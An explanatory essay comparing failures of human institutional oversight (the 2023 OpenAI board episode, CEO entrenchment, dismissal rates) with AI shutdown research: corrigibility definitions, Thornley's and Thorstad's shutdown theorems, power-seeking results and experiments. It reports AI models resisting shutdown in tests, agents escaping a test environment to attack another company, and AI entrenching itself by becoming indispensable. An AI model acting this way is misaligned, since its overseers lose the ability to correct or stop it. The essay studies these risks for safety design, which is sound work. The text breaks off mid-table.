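# Human institutions that failed to stay correctable, and what they teach about AI shutdown design

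## What it means for a leader, an institution or an AI system to be correctable

A board of directors usually has the legal right to dismiss its company's chief executive, and a firm that builds an AI system usually has some means of switching it off, but either power may fail when someone tries to use it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back about a week later. By then 700 of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). A developer could also fail to shut down an AI system. The system might interfere with the shutdown button or hide the fault that would have led someone to press it, or the people in charge might give way when customers complain.

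Researchers in AI safety call a system *corrigible* when it tolerates or helps its overseers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. *Correctable* is a broader term. A leader, an organisation or an AI system is correctable when the people entitled to restrain, change or remove it can do so in practice. A corrigible system can still go uncorrected if nobody in charge notices what it is doing wrong, and a system with every reason to resist correction remains correctable as long as it lacks the means to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the concept of corrigibility in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, where they described the AI of their day as correctable because a programmer who found a bug could stop the system and modify it at will.

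### Principals, agents and overseers

Economists analyse delegation as a relationship between a *principal*, the party on whose behalf somebody acts, and an *agent*, the party that acts. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives employers and employees, shareholders and managers, and citizens and their representatives as examples. A principal-agent problem arises when the agent's conduct diverges from what the principal wants. Conflicting aims can cause this, but so can poor information alone. A principal who cannot observe the agent's work, or could not judge the agent's ability before hiring, may get bad results even from an agent who shares her goals. LaCroix extends the analysis to AI, with the system as the agent and a user, a developer or a person the system affects as the possible principal.

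An *overseer* is anyone with the task of watching an agent and the right to correct it, such as a board, a regulator, a safety officer or an AI developer. Overseers are generally agents themselves. A board acts for shareholders, or in OpenAI's case to carry out a charter that promised benefits to all humanity, and a regulator acts for the public. An overseer can therefore fail its own principal even when the agent it oversees does nothing unusual.

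*Removal power* is the right and the practical ability to dismiss a leader, halt an activity or shut down a system. An overseer may have only one of these. For *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. Among the cases where a stop was feasible but never came, those involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores were mostly ones where somebody could have intervened but nobody had clear authority to do so, while those involving vehicles and robots mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop.

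### The formal conditions

Soares and colleagues set four conditions for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down as it modifies itself or creates other systems, so any new agent it builds must be corrigible as well.

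Soares and colleagues wanted a system with no incentive to resist correction, and they thought it unwise to build one that has the incentive but is prevented from acting on it. For example, if programmers add a penalty for deception to an agent's goals, the agent still gains if they hold a false belief about it, so it has a reason to look for ways of influencing them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. Company statutes and constitutions mostly take the approach that Soares and colleagues rejected, by putting obstacles in the way of office-holders who may want to stay.

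Shutdown is a crude form of correction, but it is simple enough to model. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley formulated the *shutdown problem* as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses nearly the same three parts. Requiring competence rules out a machine that is safe because it does nothing. The agent must not try to cause the pressing because, as Soares and colleagues had pointed out, an agent that valued being shut down might do deliberate harm to get its programmers to press the button.

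Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that problems of this kind are close to the condition on tolerating correction but leave out deception, repair and the preservation of control. His version drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. It also specifies the circumstances in which the problem applies, because different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. Both changes make sense for people. Few would call an official uncorrectable for reporting her own serious mistake to get herself dismissed, even though she would break Thornley's rule against causing a shutdown.

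All these conditions concern the agent. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, wrote the overseer into the definition. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot first chooses what to say, which may influence the person. The person then makes a request H, where H = 0 means "shut down". The chatbot decides whether to comply, and S = 0 means that it and any subagents it has created have in fact shut down. U stands for the resulting value to the human, with zero as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt call the system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three requirements:

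- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If one sets the request to "shut down", whatever the earlier conversation would have produced, shutdown follows with certainty.
- **Vigilance:** the system ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she should expect a worse result from letting it continue than from stopping it.
- **Caution:** E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does not, on average, leave the human below the neutral level.

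Without caution, an obedient agent with a vigilant overseer could still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable, since the overseer would then have good reason never to ask for it.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable system has an expected value to the human of at least zero. The human asks for shutdown, and gets it, whenever she should expect continuing to be worse than stopping. In all other cases continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the overall expected value is no lower than if the system always shut down. The caution requirement ensures that always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero. But the guarantee doesn't rule out manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power could satisfy all three requirements, because the good it does outweighs the manipulation.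 A successful chief executive who fills the board with friends would be in much the same position.

### The steps of a correction

For a correction to succeed among people, several things have to go right in turn, and the formal conditions cover them unevenly.

| Step | Soares and colleagues | Carey and Everitt | Outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not resist | Tolerates or assists correction | Obedience | How to build such an agent |
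| The overseer learns of the fault | Does not deceive | Vigilance | Facts that third parties hold back |
| The overseer judges independently | Does not manipulate | Vigilance | Pressure from investors, staff or future employers |
| The overseer heeds warnings | No condition | Vigilance | Why a person with the warning in hand goes ahead |
| Others carry out the order | Repairs broken safety measures | Obedience, including any subagents | Staff or suppliers who refuse |
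| The removal power lasts | Preserves the ability to correct | Caution | Overseers who give the power away |

The three failures of vigilance have little in common: a board never sees the true accounts, a regulator hopes for a job in the industry, and a manager reads the engineers' warning and proceeds anyway. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others, yet the formal model represents each as a missing shutdown request. The model also makes vigilance easy, since a human who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant. Real overseers lose money and goodwill with every stop, and lose more if the alarm was false.

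Carrying out a shutdown order can be harder than pressing a button. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a blog post written after Altman's return, considers an engineer who discovers that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, is about to copy itself across the internet. The engineer would have to switch off ChatGPT, several services for programmers and any experimental copies inside the company, perhaps without a full list of them, and would also need Microsoft to switch off its own versions. The post also cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to produce offensive messages. Microsoft withdrew Tay 16 hours after its release in 2016, then accidentally put it back online about a week later.

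### Who has drawn the comparison, and when it holds

The OpenAI affair prompted several writers to compare the two kinds of failure. *Why can't you just turn it off?*, a November 2023 forum post by a writer posting as Roko, presents the dismissal as an attempt to stop a rush towards smarter-than-human AI. It argues that the attempt failed because people cared a great deal about money and little about small changes in the risk of extinction, and that they would behave the same way if a dangerous AI system had to be switched off. The post adds that people may not take the danger seriously early on and may be unable to act on it later. Its factual premise is doubtful. Commenters questioned whether worry about AI risk had influenced the board at all, and Second Thoughts quotes the journalist Ezra Klein's conclusion, from interviews on both sides, that the dispute was purely about control.

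The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita made a more developed argument in *Harvard Business Review* that December. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) asks what AI safety and corporate governance research can teach each other, and draws five lessons and a warning. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarises them as follows: a company that is serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives; even inventive structures struggle to contain the profit motive; directors need positive reasons to pursue the social goal, not just independence; the best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable; and boards need "cognitive distance", or members who see the risks differently from the developers.

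OpenAI's legal structure gave investors no formal say over the board, but it didn't stop Microsoft from offering to hire Altman and his colleagues. According to Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell, Tallarita sees this as close to buying the company without paying its shareholders. A contract strict enough to prevent this would make the company less attractive to investors, who would prefer firms that left more room for profit.

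The warning concerns *residual rights of control*, the rights to decide whatever a contract did not foresee. Corporate law relies on these rights, but they are useless if the asset is an AI system that no longer responds to its owner. Tallarita concludes that governments must step in with controls like those on nuclear proliferation. His point about profit holds even if the AI always obeys. But a government could no more control an unresponsive system than a board could, so public control helps with that danger only if it acts before the system stops responding.

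*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) asks how well the usual remedies for principal-agent problems, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, would work on AI agents. Kolt doubts all three. Profit-sharing relies on self-interest, which an AI agent may lack, and giving it self-interest would create the conflict of interest that profit-sharing is meant to fix. People struggle to monitor agents that act at superhuman speed and scale. Enforcement by termination may be too disruptive where much depends on the system, or the system may resist it. Kolt also thinks that human agents typically do harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often do it through incompetence. This bears on an earlier debate among Robin Hanson, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson about how far principal-agent research can predict AI risk.

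One reader of the forum post objected that people who ask about turning it off mean the AI, whereas the events at OpenAI were about "turning off the AI company, not the AI". The reader is right that no model resisted anything in November 2023. Employees did, with a rival ready to hire them and a lucrative share sale pending. But the objection overlooks the people involved in every AI shutdown. We can still draw a test from it. A failure mechanism *carries over* when the conditions that produced it among people also hold for an AI system, and a similar outcome is not enough.

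The test gives a mixed result for the staff revolt. The revolt worked because much of the firm's value lay in people who could leave together. A model cannot resign, so it cannot put that kind of pressure on its developer, but the developer's employees and customers can still apply it, and for them the mechanism carries over unchanged.

An executive may cling to office for the salary or the status, but an AI system that wants neither lacks those reasons to resist shutdown. It might still resist because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, but that claim needs its own evidence, which the executive's case doesn't provide. In the Volkswagen emissions fraud, the cars cheated on their tests because managers and engineers had programmed them to. Perez observes that the law on stopping machines has always assumed that people do the evading while machines stay inert. That may be changing,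 because an AI agent that can work against its own shutdown breaks the assumption.

### What failed cases cannot show

The OpenAI dismissal is well known because it was reversed. Cases that writers choose because a correction failed can show how corrections go wrong, but not how often. Perez gives an example from outside AI. Before dawn on 27 February 2026, a man named Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. This case alone would suggest that bystanders do not intervene, but Perez also cites a study of camera footage by Richard Philpot and colleagues in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts.

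The same caution applies to large collections. Of the 1,213 AI incidents that Perez retained for analysis, about 80 per cent involved no stop. This figure can't be used to estimate how often correction fails, because the database collects reports of harm, and a fault that an engineer caught in time may never enter it. Laboratory tests in which models resist shutdown have a similar limit. Perez takes them as proof that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common, and Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. Estimating frequency requires a sample chosen without regard to outcome, such as every attempt by boards in a given period to dismiss a chief executive.

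Some efforts to stop AI systems have succeeded, including two in 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order, and the fact that the order worked does not settle whether it was justified. Weeks later, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing its source. OpenAI, the agents' overseer, played no part in stopping the attack and traced it to them four days later.

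## Why an agent may have reason to resist removal

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist correction because they expected most capable agents to have one. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification, almost whatever those goals were. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, now known as *instrumental convergence*. Some things help an agent achieve its final goals across a wide range of goals and situations, so agents with very different goals have reason to pursue them. Staying in operation is the simplest example. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so even an agent with no survival instinct can have reason to avoid being shut down.

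The same reasoning applies to corrections short of shutdown. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reprints material from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that aims to fill the world with titanium cubes. If its developers gave it a different goal, there would be fewer cubes, so it has a reason to stop them, much as a person who objects to murder would refuse a pill that made murder attractive. The post also makes the stronger claim that as a system gets better at solving hard problems, it will get better at evading its developers' safeguards, because solving hard problems is largely a matter of finding ways round obstacles. That may be right, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on it.

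A simple calculation is enough to give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0, and expects someone to press the shutdown button with probability 0.3. Interfering would cut that probability to 0.05 but lower the agent's payoff by 1 whether or not the button is pressed. The agent's expected payoff is 7 if it does nothing and 8.5 if it interferes.

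| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |
| Interfere | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 − 1 = 8.5 |

The agent interferes even though none of the numbers represents fear or a wish to live. Interfering raises its chance of getting 10 by 0.25, which adds 2.5 to its expected value, and subtracts only 1. The agent would have no reason to interfere if doing so subtracted more than 2.5, or if shutdown were worth more than 6 to it, perhaps because a successor would finish most of the work.

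The agent must also know about the button and have some means of affecting it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people can shut it down, and it has no way to stop them, so its goals do not affect whether it shuts down.

### When a preference for staying on leads to interference

Thornley replaces the numbers with general conditions. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing or try to cause it, and its choice affects only how likely a press is. Its "preferences" need not be feelings of any kind, since it only has to act as if it had them. Thornley assumes that:

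- the agent's preference between two prospects stays the same whatever else is on offer;
- it thinks at least one step ahead;
- it is indifferent to button manipulation as such, and cares only about what follows from it;
- it does not mind how probability is divided among outcomes that it ranks equally;
- if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
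- it prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.

He proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the pressing if it prefers the button pressed. Because the agent does not care about tampering as such, it finds each of these futures equally good whichever action came before. The three actions differ only in how likely they make each future, so the agent takes the one that makes its preferred future most likely.

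This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley argues that a useful agent will usually have one. He imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short run or a long one, with zero to five discoveries in each, and it prefers more discoveries to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it has no preference between a short run and a long run with three discoveries each. It prefers a long run with four discoveries to a long run with three, so it must also prefer the long run with four to the short run with three. By the same reasoning, each short run can tie with at most one long run. At most six of the 36 pairs are therefore ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a reason to care when it shuts down. The argument requires *completeness*, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent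 between them.

The first theorem also leaves out the sacrifice an agent makes to interfere, which was 1 in the example. Thornley's third theorem includes this sacrifice and relates its size to the agent's patience. If the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in its second period than 50 in its first, it will give up the 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent the 101. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice, and an agent with no patience would be nearly useless. The general result allows for sacrifices made either to prevent a shutdown or to cause one, so it does not prove that every patient agent will try to keep running.

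Developers might try to break the third condition by training an agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that they could be sure of the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it saw in training, and still use a decoy button or a misleading argument. Its dislike might also be too weak. In the example, a dislike worth 2 lowers the value of interfering from 8.5 to 6.5, so the agent leaves the button alone. If the agent later meets a task worth 100, interfering is still worth 92 and leaving the button alone is worth 70, so it interferes.

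### What changes when somebody asks

Thorstad accepts Thornley's proof but disputes its relevance to catastrophes. His counterexample is his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. Left to itself, the dog prefers to eat the thing, but once Thorstad has asked, it prefers to let go. Thornley's agent is like the dog before the request, since nobody has yet told it to shut down. Thorstad adds a stage at which a human may ask it to shut down, and argues that the request can change the agent's choice in two ways.

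An urgent shutdown request is evidence of danger, because people do not usually make one without a reason. An agent that receives one should therefore raise its estimate of the harm it will do by carrying on. In the worked example, suppose the overseer presses the button only when finishing the task would do damage, which the agent values at −20. Leaving the button alone is still worth 7. If the agent interferes, it wrongly carries on in a quarter of all cases, which lowers the value by 5. Interfering also subtracts the usual 1, so it is worth only 1. The damage need not be serious for interference to be the worse choice. The work that the agent completes against the overseer's wishes only has to be worth less than 4.

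But these values are the agent's own. If it doesn't care about the damage that worries the overseer, the request gives it accurate information but no reason to stop. It may also think the overseer is badly informed, as a chief executive often does when the board loses confidence in her. Thorstad replies that anyone whose argument relies on such an agent must state and defend the assumption that it will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. This is a fair demand for the existential catastrophes he is concerned with, because an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment and still stop when people tell it emphatically that it is about to destroy them. The demand is easier to meet for smaller harms, where a system with mostly good values might reasonably conclude that its overseer was mistaken and continue.

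Thorstad also argues that an agent may value heeding requests for its own sake. It would then distinguish between obeying a request and tampering after one, even if everything that followed were the same. Such an agent violates the condition of indifference to button manipulation, so Thornley's theorem does not apply to it. Thornley had already identified this condition as the natural one to violate, so the two disagree about training. Thornley thinks developers cannot be confident that they have instilled a strong and general aversion to tampering. Thorstad answers that they need to instill that specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop.

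Thorstad shows that the theorem alone gives no reason to think catastrophic resistance likely. Thornley's case for caution still holds, because a developer who wants assurance that a system will not tamper needs to know which of the conditions the system violates, and so far has no reliable way to find out.

### Whether most goals favour staying on

Instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals, but Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals at once. Staying in operation may help with one and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Predicting what the agent will do therefore requires knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. If the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, carrying on would defeat many of the goals it might have. The agent still has an instrumental reason to stay in operation, but other reasons may outweigh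 it.

Some researchers have tried to make the claim precise by counting how many possible goals favor staying on. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to a single final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign four different values to these states at random, shutdown gets the highest value a quarter of the time, so staying on is the best plan in three cases out of four. Staying on is usually better because it gives the agent more final states to choose from, even though the agent places no special value on operating.

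Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent's actions move it between states and a reward function specifies how much each state is worth. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, they proved that when an environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which the agent can be shut down have these symmetries. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) attributes the tendency to the structure of the environment rather than to human-like motives, and makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

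Real systems rarely find the optimal plan, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to any *retargetable* decision-maker, including many that choose imperfectly. Roughly, a decision-maker is retargetable if rearranging what it receives reward for can redirect its choices. The extended result still describes goals taken from the full range of possibilities, whereas developers use training to select the goals they want.

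In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine the effect of training, starting from the premise that good behaviour in training is compatible with more than one goal. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar use the term *training-compatible goal set* for all the goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training.

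The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to states that it never visited in training. If a training-compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice, it must give the shutdown state a high reward, because the agent collects that reward only once but could return to some of the other states repeatedly. Suppose the rewards for shutdown and one of these repeatable states are swapped. The agent can now collect the high reward many times by staying on, so shutdown is no longer the best choice. Training never reached either state, so the new goal is just as compatible with the agent's training record as the old one.

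If there are *n* suitable repeatable states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least *n* counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90 per cent when there are nine such states. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that this goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that the agent gives future rewards nearly as much weight as present ones, and that nothing it can reach from the new situation appeared in its training. The assumption about negative rewards matters because an agent that expected more bad than good from carrying on would have a reason to stop.

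Thorstad disputes the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. Suppose you come across somebody's pet albino snake, unattended. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. You have never faced this situation, but your experience of property and animals makes you very likely to walk away. Under the assumption, the chance that an agent would walk away could be no higher than one half, and would fall with each extra option. Current AI systems do not behave like this. They learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

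The objection undermines the step from counting goals to estimating probabilities, but not the count itself. How far the estimate falls depends on how strongly training favours goals that accept shutdown. With nine repeatable states, each of those goals would have to be nine times as likely as each of its counterparts to bring the odds to even. The snake example suggests that ordinary learning produces preferences much stronger than that. Whether it does so for shutdown is an empirical question, and Thorstad accepts that developers may be giving their models too little experience of shutdown requests.

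These theorems also do not fully describe actual systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, and treats it as an open question whether leading models represent shutdown as undesirable at all. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is a convergent goal but questions how much this predicts in many situations, because an agent's options often cannot be ranked by how much power they offer. It predicts more when an agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. So there is least reason to expect resistance from a system with few means of affecting the world, and more reason to expect it from one that could put itself beyond anyone's control.

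### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

Economists have a comparable theory about people. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) leave open whether managers want wealth, fame or perquisites. They argue that a manager gets into a position to pursue any of these by spending the company's money on things that are worth more under him than under anyone else.

One of their examples is a chief executive with a background in railways, who must choose between upgrading the company's railway and paying a dividend. Suppose, with invented figures, that the upgrade costs 100 and would earn 90 under him but only 60 under the best available replacement. The shareholders lose 10 on the upgrade. But once they have spent the money, dismissing him would cost them another 30, and he can use that in bargaining over his pay.

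In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the manager maximises βV + (1 − β)w, where V is the value of the company before his pay, w is his pay and β is the fraction of the shares he owns. If he owns 1 per cent of the shares and can bargain for half of the 30, he loses 0.1 on his shares and gains 14.85 in pay, after subtracting the part of that pay he bears as a shareholder, so he makes the upgrade. As long as β is small, he will keep investing in his own speciality after it stops benefiting the company.

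An investment has to be hard to reverse to entrench a manager. Hiring more workers does little, because a successor can easily dismiss them, but a specialised plant that would sell only at a heavy loss ties the company to the person who runs it best. The board also has to allow the investment, usually because it knows too little to object. By the time it understands what has happened, the money has been spent, and keeping the manager may in fact be its best option.

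Anyone who values a job can do something similar. Shleifer and Vishny mention a secretary who devises a filing system that nobody else can follow, and managers who prefer personal promises to written contracts. Employees and customers who trust the manager's word may leave when he does. The director Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, Steve Ross, left. Shleifer and Vishny use such promises to explain why a company's shares may jump when its chief executive suddenly dies, even though firing him would have been a mistake. The company would lose his relationships if it fired him, but it keeps many of them when he dies and no longer has to pay him.

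The agent in the button example made a press less likely to get through, whereas the entrenched manager leaves the board's power intact but makes the company lose more if the board uses it. The manager doesn't have to disobey an order, because the board never gives one. Carey and Everitt's caution requirement is meant to rule this out. An AI system could entrench itself in the same way without wanting a salary, for instance by building software for its developer that no other system could maintain. The mechanism applies if the system gains something from continuing, controls resources that belong to its principal, and can commit them irreversibly before anyone sees the consequences.

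The evidence that managers entrench themselves deliberately is weaker than the theory. Shleifer and Vishny cite studies in which companies lost market value when they announced acquisitions, as one would expect if managers made the acquisitions to protect their jobs. But a manager might also overspend on railways because he likes them. Shleifer and Vishny reject this explanation but admit that it would be extremely difficult to rule out with data.

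### Why boards rarely dismiss chief executives

Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, tried to measure entrenchment. He collected departures of American chief executives between 1970 and 2006 and used *Wall Street Journal* reports to decide which were dismissals. Boards dismissed about 2 per cent of chief executives a year. To judge whether that was too few, he modelled a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and weighs the cost of replacing them. He then asked how costly boards would have to consider dismissal for it to be this rare.

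The answer was about $1.3 billion, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of Taylor's business school. About $300 million of this was a real cost to the company, including severance pay, search fees and disruption. The remaining $1 billion was entrenchment, a cost to directors rather than shareholders. In the model, removing entrenchment would lead boards to dismiss 13 per cent of chief executives a year and would raise shareholder value by 3 per cent. According to the more cautious published abstract, the average board must believe that a dismissal costs shareholders at least $200 million, and most of that amount is due to entrenchment.

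A higher dismissal rate would not necessarily be better. Taylor notes that shareholders might sensibly accept some entrenchment to attract a talented chief executive, and his model does not cover that earlier choice. Companies also vary widely around the average. In the larger half of the S&P 500, an index of leading American companies, he found almost no entrenchment, possibly because directors there care more about their public reputations.

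Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, also found that boards dismiss too few chief executives. In his newer data, which cover 3,627 North American companies between 1994 and 2019, boards dismissed about 3 per cent a year. He estimates that average pay would fall by 9.1 per cent without entrenchment, because a board that cannot credibly threaten dismissal has to motivate its chief executive with money. Board independence made surprisingly little difference, with dismissal about 15 per cent more costly for the less independent boards.

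exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* classifies about three in ten chief executive departures between 2017 and 2025 as forced. The annual rate of dismissal may still be low, since most chief executives do not leave in any given year. Companies with poor results were only slightly more likely than others to change chief executive in 2025. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) puts the rate at 14 per cent for S&P 500 companies in the bottom quarter for shareholder returns, against 12 per cent for the rest. These Conference Board figures include retirements and planned successions, so they are only a rough guide to how boards respond to failure.

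Taylor's billion dollars measures the part of boards' reluctance to dismiss chief executives that real costs to the company do not explain, not how strongly chief executives resist. Taylor suggests that directors may dislike the work and stress of a dismissal, may not want to lose a friend or business ally, or may not care enough about shareholders. Any of these could hold back a board even if the chief executive would leave quietly. von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023) found another reason for reluctance, which is that directors linked to a forced dismissal lose votes at later re-elections.

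Chief executives can also make boards more reluctant to dismiss them. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* models a board whose directors may face retaliation from the chief executive if they vote for dismissal and lose. But dismissal rates alone can't show whether directors hold back out of fear of retaliation or out of friendship. The rates are better evidence about overseers than about agents, since even an AI system that never resisted anything could have an overseer as reluctant to remove it as Taylor's boards are to dismiss a chief executive.

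### Which motives the argument needs

People may hold on to office because they want the income or status, or because they fear what will happen to them afterwards. Taylor cites research in which dismissed chief executives who went on to run another company ran one 90 per cent smaller. These motives make the position itself valuable to its holder. Someone with an instrumental motive values the position only as a means to something else. For example, a chief executive who cared nothing for money or rank could still fight dismissal because she wanted to see a railway finished.

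The formal argument needs only the instrumental motive. The theorems contain no term for fear or status, so the fact that a machine feels neither does not refute them. They require an agent that plans, expects its goals to go better if it keeps running, and places too little value on leaving the decision to others. Experiments on models have to test whether training produces such agents. Shleifer and Vishny's theory comes closest to a human counterpart because it also leaves the manager's final aims open, but it still assumes that he profits from keeping his job.

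The two kinds of motive call for different remedies. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that generous severance pay may reduce a manager's need to entrench himself, which makes sense if he wants the income. Severance offers much less to someone who wants the railway finished. She may leave willingly if her successor will finish it, but that gives an executive who wants the status no reason to go. Similarly, the agent in the button example stopped interfering once it could expect more than 6 of its 10 from being replaced. But overseers often want to shut a system down because its goals are wrong, and the replacement they have in mind will not share those goals.

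## What tests of shutdown in AI models have found

Thorstad considers an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research the most comprehensive test so far of whether AI models resist shutdown. The researchers asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models received a notice that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

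Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the message added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under a prompt with the same wording. The researchers sometimes put their instructions in the user's message and sometimes in the developer's standing instructions, which may explain the difference.

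Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, think unclear instructions explain the result. The models had instructions to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, and could not do both. The team told three leading models that shutdown came first and that they could comply by continuing to run the command. Thorstad reports that resistance then disappeared. He adds that most of the trouble in the original experiment came from Grok 4, so the other twelve models' results might count as evidence against widespread resistance.

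In the clarified version, a model with problems left to solve still has a reason to keep running, so the result does not refute the argument from instrumental convergence. It shows that a second instruction can outweigh that reason. This is reassuring if developers can set a model's priorities in a sentence, but less so if training gives models goals that are not in any prompt. Developers would also have to include the instruction before they knew it was needed.

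### Shutdown requests in the middle of ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) describes a way to turn the record of almost any task into a shutdown test. The researchers cut the record off at some point, insert a shutdown request and ask a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from its trusted operator.

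The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains software bugs to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions between real programmers and AI systems. The researchers tested each item with seven models, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 trials.

The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Grok 4.6, a successor to the model that resisted most in the maths test, stayed below 0.5 per cent on all three. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, but only 0.9 per cent on SWE-bench, so a low rate on one kind of work does not reliably predict a low rate on another.

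Some apparent resistance may be justified suspicion. An agent that reads files and web pages can encounter text planted by an attacker, so it should not obey every message telling it to stop. Biyani and colleagues therefore ran a version of their test with no signature and no trusted operator. They also planted shutdown requests in files and query results, where stopping would be a mistake.

| Model | Ignored or refused, with signature check | Ignored or refused, without it | Stopped by a planted request |
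|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
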